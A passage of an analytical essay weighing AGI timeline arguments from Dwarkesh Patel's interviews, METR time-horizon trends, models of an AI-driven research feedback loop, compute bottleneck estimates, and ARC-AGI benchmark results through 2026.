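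Patel suggested that agency might take as little computing power to develop as reasoning had. Reasoning had looked very hard, he said, yet developers achieved it by using a small fraction of a model's computing power for reinforcement learning. Besiroglu answered that reasoning took so little only because so much was already in place. In 2015, developers would first have needed tens of thousands of chips and trillions of words of training data. He expected agency to take years of work and then look simple in hindsight too.

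Patel then suggested that language models might be the big missing piece and that they now needed only additions. Erdil replied that AlphaZero, which had taught itself Go and chess, had looked just as promising, but people had struggled to extend its methods to maths. The comparison is a fair warning, but a language model starts with knowledge of almost every subject, while AlphaZero knew only its games.

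### Easy for people, hard for AI

Besiroglu used Moravec's paradox to explain why the missing abilities should be so hard to develop when AI can already do advanced maths. According to the paradox, AI tends to progress fastest on things people find hard and to struggle with things they find easy. For example, computers could multiply hundred-digit numbers long before they could do almost anything else. Besiroglu attributed this pattern to evolution, which has had little time to improve people at recent activities such as advanced language and chess, so machines can overtake them there fairly easily.

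The paradox also makes AI's achievements easy to misread. Someone who wins programming contests is probably a good engineer, because the two skills go together in people. Besiroglu said the link was weaker in AI. OpenAI's o3-mini was perhaps the best model at contest problems in early 2025, but not the best at helping people write code.

Patel used the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He said long-term planning separates people from other animals, so it must be recent, and AI should master it quickly. Erdil thought that animals already pursued long-term goals, and that people had pulled ahead mainly through language and culture, which let each generation learn from the last. He suggested that giving AI the abilities animals have might be enough for AGI. Patel thought a person would adapt better than a lion to hunting lizards in the Sahara. Erdil thought a person with no relevant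 experience would do only slightly better. They did not settle whether agency is an ancient skill, as Erdil's reading of the paradox requires, or a recent one, as Patel's does.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite Moravec's paradox, but to support an earlier date. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI.

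Erdil's other main argument was that jobs require more abilities than their descriptions suggest. People think travel agents book hotels and flights, but he said this takes up only a small fraction of their time. He thought more bullish forecasters went wrong by assuming that jobs are simpler than they are.

Erdil illustrated the gap between knowing and doing with Claude, which spent two days stuck in a cave in *Pokémon Red* despite knowing the way out. Patel said the model only had to connect its knowledge to its actions. "Yeah, but is that easy?" Erdil asked. In the earlier interview, Kokotajlo had blamed some of the same model's mistakes on poor vision, because it sometimes mistook its own character for another one on the screen. If poor vision also kept Claude in the cave, that was an engineering problem, but better vision would not help a model that fails to use what it knows.

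Besiroglu's test with a newly released Steam game would help to separate these explanations. The AI would need all three of his missing capabilities at once. The nearest evidence so far comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page for a 2026 model. In a quote on the page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI on unfamiliar problems, calls the model a step change in solving novel environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. That is close to the skill Besiroglu had in mind, although his test also requires the AI to sustain it through a whole commercial game.

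Scott Alexander told Patel that the *AI 2027* team cared less about when AI would gain the last uniquely human abilities, because they expected faster research to produce them. Erdil and Besiroglu's list of missing capabilities could therefore be correct without ruling out AGI by 2027.

### The length of the tasks

Patel's strongest evidence against the count was METR's trend. He told Erdil and Besiroglu that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, so by 2030 it might handle tasks that take a person a month or a year.

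METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve that can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can run unattended.

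In spring 2025 the 50% horizon was about an hour. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is 7.4 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches a working month in mid-2029 and a working year of 2,000 hours in 2031. If it doubles every four months, it reaches a working month in autumn 2027 and a working year at the end of 2028.

The faster rate has fitted better since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses more tasks, gives a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period and 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Starting from one hour in spring 2025, the horizon would have reached slightly under three hours by then if it had doubled every seven months, and about six if it had doubled every four. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities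 (again)*, gives the 95% range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end is well above the slower trend. Weeks earlier, she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026.

The range is so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for the newest models, and since May 2026 it has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

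One reanalysis suggests that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the dates above by five to eight months. Separately, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore easier than it looked, but the doublings since spring 2025 have all been at horizons above 30 minutes.

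Erdil objected that the tasks are too tidy. METR needs problems it can score, such as minimizing a model's error on some data or repairing a model after someone has scrambled part of it. He said researchers do not spend their days on such problems. A person who solved them would probably make a good researcher, but an AI might lack many other skills that any person has. METR largely agrees. Its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

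Horizons depend very heavily on how tidy the tasks are. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon on easily checked software tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. At the untidy extreme, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long at 80% success. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

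Erdil was right that the measured tasks are tidier than real work, but that difference does not account for his date of 2045. A factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings, which take less than two years at the fast rate and about three at the slow one. If the gap stayed constant, AI would handle a month of real work between 2029 and 2032. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make those dates later. A date of 2045 would require AI to improve far more slowly at messy work than at tidy work, or messy work to depend on something that the trend does not measure.

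The trend also does not show how long a horizon is needed. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their method had "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponded to full automation. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies.

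### This decade or bust

Both camps expect the chance of AGI in any given year to fall after about 2030 if it has not arrived by then, because companies cannot keep raising their spending on training so fast. After that, computing power can grow only as fast as chips improve and the economy expands. On the *AI 2027* side, Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

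Suppose AGI needs between one and nine more orders of magnitude of computing power, with each whole number equally likely. While computing power grows tenfold a year, the chance of reaching AGI is about 11% each year, or 44% over four years. If the next tenfold increase takes three years, the chance drops to less than 4% a year.

A similar limit may apply sooner to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* argues that horizons would probably grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand as fast.

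The two camps disagree about how likely AGI is to arrive before growth in computing power slows. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect slower growth if AI doesn't contribute to research, but in their scenario AI takes over that research while computing power is still growing fast. Erdil thinks AI will probably need most of the remaining orders of magnitude of computing power, so his median of 2045 is about fifteen years after the slowdown begins.

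## Whether AI that does AI research speeds itself up

Alexander and Kokotajlo's dates depend on a feedback loop. AI coders prepare experiments faster than people can, so researchers test more ideas. Some of those ideas lead to better algorithms, which get more work out of the same chips. A company can then train a better AI researcher and run more copies of it to look for further improvements. If this makes progress accelerate rapidly while the number of chips stays nearly fixed, the result is a software-only intelligence explosion.

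Patel used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as an example when he put the argument to Erdil and Besiroglu. Besiroglu estimated that by spring 2025 the same capability cost perhaps a hundredth as much to run. Patel reasoned that savings like this would let many more AIs work on the next improvement, and that more efficient training would let them run more experiments on the same chips. Besiroglu accepted the logic but doubted that the feedback loop would be strong enough to make progress accelerate.

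### Where the multipliers come from

*AI 2027* measures the feedback loop with an R&D progress multiplier, which is the number of months of ordinary progress researchers make in one month with AI's help. Patel asked Kokotajlo to use it to estimate how soon the field would have reached its 2025 level if superhuman coders had existed in 2017.

Kokotajlo said that researchers would still have had to make every discovery by trial and error, including that language models mattered. They might have worked five times faster, because the code for small experiments would have been ready almost at once. But computing power would have grown at its usual pace, so he put overall progress at about 2.5 times its actual speed. At that rate, eight years of progress would have taken a little over three years, and the AI of 2025 would have arrived in 2020. The 2.5 is a rough halving of the fivefold speedup,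 since he credits algorithms with about half of all progress. Adding the other half, which continues at its usual pace, would give three.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in writing how they arrived at a fivefold speedup. They assume that superhuman coders do the programming about 100 times faster, while experiments take as long to run as before and people still have to interpret them. If programming took up half of a researcher's time and nothing else changed, even instant programming would only double the pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect more because researchers would reorganise their work around faster coding. For example, a company could give all its chips to its most urgent project, since the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. They guess that this would speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times. Smaller experiments would multiply the pace by another 1.2 to 2,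 and so would wasting less computing power on bugs. After some smaller adjustments the product is 5.8, and they settled on 5.

The same method gave 417 for full automation, but they set that figure aside because it felt too high. They acknowledge that this is a reason to think 5 is also too high. Their figure of 25 is based mostly on surveys of researchers.

The multiplier of 250 is based on a survey of eight people who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Better choice of experiments alone accounted for a speedup of 3.25 times. The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as better than the best human by twice the gap between the median and best researcher. Since 3.25 squared is about ten, the multiplier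 rises from 25 to 250. This assumes that each further jump in skill speeds up research as much as the jump from a median to a top researcher, although the eight answers cover only differences among people.

Alexander told Patel that the team's timelines resemble a forecast of 2070 or 2100, except that the last 50 to 70 years all happen during 2027 and 2028. Patel thought a fivefold speedup was plausible but asked how it could grow to 1,000-fold within a year.

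### Whether chips hold research back

Patel doubted that adding researchers would help much, partly because friends at the labs had told him that a core pre-training team of 20 or 30 people makes the algorithmic breakthroughs. If it did, he would expect Google to move its smartest staff onto the problem, and OpenAI to hire every Harvard maths PhD and train them for six months. The labs were hiring, but not as if a shortage of researchers were holding them back.

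Besiroglu gave Patel a similar argument from the history of software. He thought researchers and computing power were complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Traditional software has improved by about 30% a year, roughly in step with hardware. AI software did the same until the deep learning era, when progress in algorithms accelerated along with the growth in computing power. Breakthroughs also tend to come from labs with many chips, not from universities. Several of the most important ones, including the transformer design behind today's language models, made fuller use of chips. Besiroglu added that researchers overstate the role of ideas because a neat derivation helps persuade reviewers.

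Computing power had risen along with progress, but Patel was not convinced that it had caused the progress, because OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far fewer chips. Erdil replied that complements work in both directions, so a company with plenty of chips can still fall behind if it wastes them. He is right that OpenAI's success does not refute complementarity, but it does show that research quality can make a large difference at a given level of computing power. Kokotajlo based his reply on this point.

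Kokotajlo told Patel that he accepted steeply diminishing returns to adding researchers in parallel. His multipliers depend more on serial speed, or how fast each researcher works, and on research taste, which lets a researcher get further with the same chips. In the scenario, serial speed rises from about 20 to 90 times human speed, after which going faster hardly helps, and by mid-2027 only taste and computing power still matter much.

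Alexander makes the same case in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, saying that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has been algorithmic progress. This shows how much algorithms have contributed, but not that they would have improved as quickly with a fixed number of chips, because the chip supply was growing throughout.

Patel also questioned whether a million AIs could organise themselves so quickly, since no human bureaucracy has worked well from its first day. The scenario allows six to eight months for this, but he suggested five years. Kokotajlo answered that at 50 times human speed, five years would give the AIs 250 years of experience. That speedup applies to problems they can solve by thinking and talking to each other, but it doesn't shorten an experiment that occupies a cluster of chips for a month.

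The two sides disagree less than their AGI dates suggest. When Patel asked about the chance of a software-only explosion if AGI did arrive in 2027, Besiroglu called it "quite high". He reasoned that so little computing power would be available by then that large software gains must have produced the AGI.

### How high the ceiling could be

The formula in *GATE* is a constant-elasticity production function, and a version with two inputs fits this dispute. Here *Y* is research output, *L* is research labour and *C* is computing power for experiments:

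Y = (aL^r + (1−a)C^r)^(1/r).

The weight *a* sets how much labour counts, and *r* corresponds to ρ in *GATE*. Suppose *L* and *C* both start at 1, *a* is 0.5, and AI then multiplies labour while *C* stays fixed. The values of *r* below and the results are illustrative.

| Research labour | Output at r = −1 | Output at r = −0.2 | Output at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
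| 100 times | 2.0 times | 6.0 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 10.4 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times | No ceiling |

When *r* is negative, the ceiling is 0.5^(1/*r*), which is 2 at *r* = −1 and 32 at *r* = −0.2. At *r* = 0, the function becomes the square root of *L* × *C*, which keeps rising as long as labour does.

Even if output has a limit, it may be too far away to matter for years. At *r* = −0.2, a thousand times as much labour brings output only a third of the way to its limit. This is why Erdil asked both whether the shortage of chips would stop software from improving and how far software could improve before that happened.

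The function also allows a rough check of Kokotajlo's guess of 25. His superhuman AI researchers are 30 times as numerous as the human ones and 30 times as fast, so they supply about 900 times as much labour. With equal weights, that produces 30 times the output at *r* = 0, 10 times at −0.2 and 2 times at −1. His guess therefore fits an *r* close to zero, or somewhat lower if the AIs' better taste counts for a lot. If *r* is −1, no number of AI researchers would produce a 25-fold increase unless labour had a much larger weight.

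### A thirtieth of the computing power

Patel argued that chips were not much of a bottleneck, citing a survey he attributed to Kokotajlo. AI researchers in the survey expected to make a third of their usual progress if they had a thirtieth of their computing power. A researcher who works 30 times as fast with the same chips has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work. If they still make a third of the usual progress in each of those hours, they make ten times the usual progress in a day.

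Patel then restated the result as progress falling by a third with a tenth of the computing power. He had changed the size of the cut and described the third of progress that remained as the amount lost, which made computing power sound less important than the survey had suggested.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's published evidence is weaker than either version. It includes an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, not a thirtieth. The median answer was 60% of their usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because researchers at the leading companies depend more on computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Multiplying by 30 gives a speed-up of about seven times, one of the factors behind their figure of 25.

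Erdil objected that the effect of one researcher losing most of their chips doesn't show what would happen if the whole industry did. A single researcher can still read about and build on what better-equipped colleagues discover. If everyone lost the same share, there would be fewer discoveries to build on.

Even a perfectly accurate answer would leave the ceiling unknown. In the function above, a thirtieth of the computing power yields a third of the progress if *r* = 0 and computing power has a weight of about 0.32, in which case there is no ceiling. The result is the same if *r* = −1 and the weight is about 0.07, but then output can never exceed 14.5 times its starting level. Besiroglu told Patel that measuring how strongly the inputs complement each other would require increasing one far more than the other. Companies rarely try this because it is inefficient.

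### Estimates from past research

Economists have had to rely on data on what companies actually spent. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 between computing power and scientists. The elasticity equals 1/(1−*r*), so this corresponds to *r* = 0. An elasticity below 1 means there is a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and measured how strongly the companies shifted towards computing power as it became far cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means researchers and chips replace each other easily.

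The second model assumes that research depends on experiments close in size to the company's largest model. The largest models have grown so much that these experiments have become more expensive, even though chips are cheaper. On this assumption the elasticity came out at about zero, so additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional experiments. Patel's point about cheaper experiments also fails in this model. Better algorithms make the computing power for experiments go further, but they do the same, by just as much, for the computing power behind the largest model, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change.

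The data cannot show which of the two models is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, and they assumed that all four companies used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. They acknowledge that this effectively holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The second estimate therefore provides little evidence about what happens when that number changes.

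Whether AI that does AI research speeds itself up depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research could improve these extrapolations, but a small experiment may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

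Even without a shortage of chips, the loop can fade because the easy improvements run out. Researchers measure this using the returns to research effort, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the returns are above one and slows if they are below one. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. They calculate that if returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

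Kokotajlo and Lifland used a much higher figure, about four, because they think efficiency measures miss the value of entirely new capabilities. By their account, Erdil and Barnett think the returns are probably near or below one after allowing for experiments and data, so software efficiency would rise less than tenfold before the explosion died out. This number accounts for much of the difference between a takeoff that lasts months and one that never begins, and nobody has measured it at a company where AI already does the research.

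In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that counting all research in one unit also implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to become both cheaper to run and able to do more kinds of research task. If it only becomes cheaper, the tasks it cannot do limit progress. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, the company spreads the same computing power over more of them.

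Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, including none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and 85% of those with the fastest fifth. But the model counts only the computing power needed to run AI researchers, not what their experiments need. Erdil and Besiroglu consider experiments the most important bottleneck, and the 49% would probably fall if they are right.

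### How much faster research has become

In April 2025 Erdil told Patel that claims of large gains from AI in research did not match the data he was seeing. In July, METR published a randomised trial that supported his view. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI, although they had expected it to save time.

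In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. This time AI reduced the time taken by 18% (about 1.2 times as fast) among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and by 4% (about 1.04 times as fast) among the newcomers. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect.

The true gain was probably larger, because the developers who relied most on AI were the least willing to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours alone. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. It now considers the trial a poor guide to how much AI helps and is changing the design.

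The companies' own figures are much higher. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's software, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, and METR's first trial showed how badly people can judge how much AI speeds them up. By August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding about twice as fast.

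None of these numbers is an R&D progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a hundredfold gain in coding to get a fivefold gain in algorithms, so doubling or quadrupling the speed of coding should have a much smaller effect on research as a whole. Some of the work also wouldn't have happened without AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that, according to the engineer in charge, would have taken a person four years. Nobody was going to spend four years on them, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of research.

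Similarly, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the autumn, reports that by mid-August AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures and says that computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

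People also still steer much of the work. More than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene at least once, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

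There is less evidence about research taste, which Kokotajlo's larger multipliers depend on most. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The models improved, but they were compared with decisions that Anthropic had picked because they went wrong.

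In a more demanding test, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the best the stronger one could achieve in about a week of work. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Whitfill and Wu assume this difficulty with small experiments in their second model.

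## Whether language models reason or only recall

An AI that does research has to handle problems nobody has solved before, and François Chollet doubted that large language models could. He and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize in their June 2024 interview with Patel. It offered half a million dollars to the first team to score 85% on a set of puzzles Chollet devised in 2019.

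### Puzzles that nobody can prepare for

Chollet described the puzzles to Patel as an IQ test that resists memorisation. Each puzzle in the set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, green lines cross a black background, and every black area they enclose turns yellow. Someone who has spotted that rule can solve the new grid in a few seconds.

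The rules draw only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which children have by about age four. He said ordinary people scored about 85%. Patel doubted that the online workers who took the test were typical. But he had shown a puzzle to friends who work in machine learning, and they were sure a language model could solve it. They gave ChatGPT a screenshot, and it missed the pattern.

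Chollet's explanation was that people confuse skill with intelligence. In his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For systems that reach the same level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)].

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from what the system has practised. Suppose a five-year-old who has never seen a certain kind of puzzle and a model trained on millions of similar ones both score 50%. They are equally skilled, but by this measure the child is much more intelligent, because the model has had far more experience and the test is closer to what it has practised.

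Chollet thought of a language model as a store of small programs, or methods, picked up from its training data. Given a problem, it fetches a suitable program and runs it. A larger model stores more programs and scores higher on most benchmarks, which he considered tests of memory, but it gets no better at writing a new program when no stored one fits. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He said that models could manage shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, whereas a model that had understood the rule would handle all of them equally well.

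He expected the solution to combine neural networks with program search, in which a computer assembles candidate programs from simple operations until one fits the examples. Search can find a rule from two or three examples but has to try an enormous number of combinations. A neural network could guess which ones to try.

### Patel's case against him

Playing devil's advocate, Patel argued that a model's need for practice shouldn't count against it, because people need practice too. Children drill for years, and a baby wouldn't become a mathematician just by being shown the axioms of set theory. Chollet agreed with much of this. He said that reasoning needs building blocks from memory and that what people learn in school is mostly memorisation. But he thought people could also combine those blocks in new ways when they met something unfamiliar.

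Patel then argued that models become more general as they grow. Small models could not do school word problems about fractions, while the best models of 2024 got 95% of them right. Chollet said the models had memorised templates for these problems and filled in new numbers. Patel's better example was Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers when given a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt. Chollet assumed it had found a suitable template in its vast training data.

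Chollet gave no evidence for that, and a critic could explain away almost any success the same way. The ARC puzzles made his position falsifiable. He said that if Patel were right, language models would do well on ARC, because the puzzles require so little knowledge.

Finally, Patel argued that most jobs may not need much novelty. He asked when a boss would notice that a new programmer was a language model. Chollet suggested sending it an ARC puzzle, but Patel wanted an example from the job itself. "Probably on the first day," Chollet said, because programming is full of new problems, and he predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. Patel then imagined a company that recorded every remote worker's screen and trained a model on the recordings. Chollet conceded that memorisation could automate almost anything that stays the same, potentially including many jobs.

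That concession limits what we can infer from his argument about when AGI will arrive. Erdil's forecast of 2045 and most of the other forecasts concern the work AI will be able to do. Chollet was asking whether AI could learn any new skill efficiently, so he could be right even if AI took over a large part of the economy. He and Patel also used "memorisation" differently. Patel pointed out that nobody says a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorised algebra.

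Patel and Chollet disagreed about what would come next. Patel said that even his most optimistic friends did not think scaling was enough. They expected developers to add a way for models to deliberate before answering, and thought this would be fairly straightforward and take a couple of years. Chollet called it the hard part. Patel also asked whether a model that scored 80% on the test within a year would put language models on the path to AGI. Chollet doubted this would happen but answered "Quite possibly, yes", as long as nobody had trained the model on material that anticipated the test.

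### Thousands of guesses, then o3

Two of Patel's friends had stayed up the night before the interview trying the puzzles. Within days one of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, had reached 50% on the public set using GPT-4o, a model that scored about 5% unaided. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* explains that GPT-4o wrote around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, and Greenblatt's system chose among them by running them on the example grids. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contest, reports a score of 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

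This works because a wrong program usually gives itself away on the examples. If each program has a probability *p* of being right, the chance of getting at least one right program in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that is right once in a thousand attempts therefore has an 87% chance of producing a right answer somewhere among 2,048.

Greenblatt's result was evidence that a language model could write a program for an unfamiliar puzzle, but it also fitted the approach Chollet had proposed, since it combined a neural network's suggestions with a search. Chollet had told Patel that letting a model write and run code was legitimate. Some of the intelligence was Greenblatt's own, because he had studied the puzzles and designed the procedure around them.

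In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024), Chollet reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle. A person would do the same work for roughly $5 a puzzle.

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and said that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He did not think it vindicated scaling, because a larger GPT-4 could not have done the same. As far as he could tell from outside OpenAI, o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning before it answered, which amounted to writing programs in ordinary language. He therefore saw o3 as a language model with the search that earlier models had lacked.

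He had a good case, since models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026. But OpenAI's o3, a system built on a language model, had passed 80% six months after he doubted that one would do it within a year. It did not strictly meet his condition, because OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, but those puzzles are meant for training and the test used different ones.

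Chollet was right that something had to be added, but he overestimated how hard it would be to add. The overestimate matters more for AGI forecasts, because an obstacle that developers clear in six months hardly changes the expected date. He has since brought his own timeline forward.

### Harder puzzles and games without rules

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the puzzles harder for AI. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public without training. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. Contest entries must run offline, without commercial models. Systems that could use such models were already well ahead. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles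 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for under $8 each.

The offline entries caught up a year later. On 4 December 2026, the organisers announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

One small experiment supports Chollet's belief in combining neural networks with program search. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a program search without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, higher than either scored alone.

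ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes how the player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions but is not told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game. To reach 100%, an AI must finish every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

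For months the best models got almost nowhere. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, gives both models less than half a percent. Then scores rose very quickly:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
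| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The developers' own features also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that these features allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. GPT-6 Astra also cost less to run with them, about $19,000 for its best result against $26,000 in the standard set-up.

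The right-hand column is the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. The organisers keep the standard set-up because it is the same for every developer's model, and because they believe a future AGI should be able to cope with it.

About 500 members of the public had played the games to set the human baseline. With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient. Chollet had told Patel he would need to see a system learn an unfamiliar task from little experience, and Astra did so in these games. However, his formula also includes everything a system knew and practised beforehand, which the action count leaves out.

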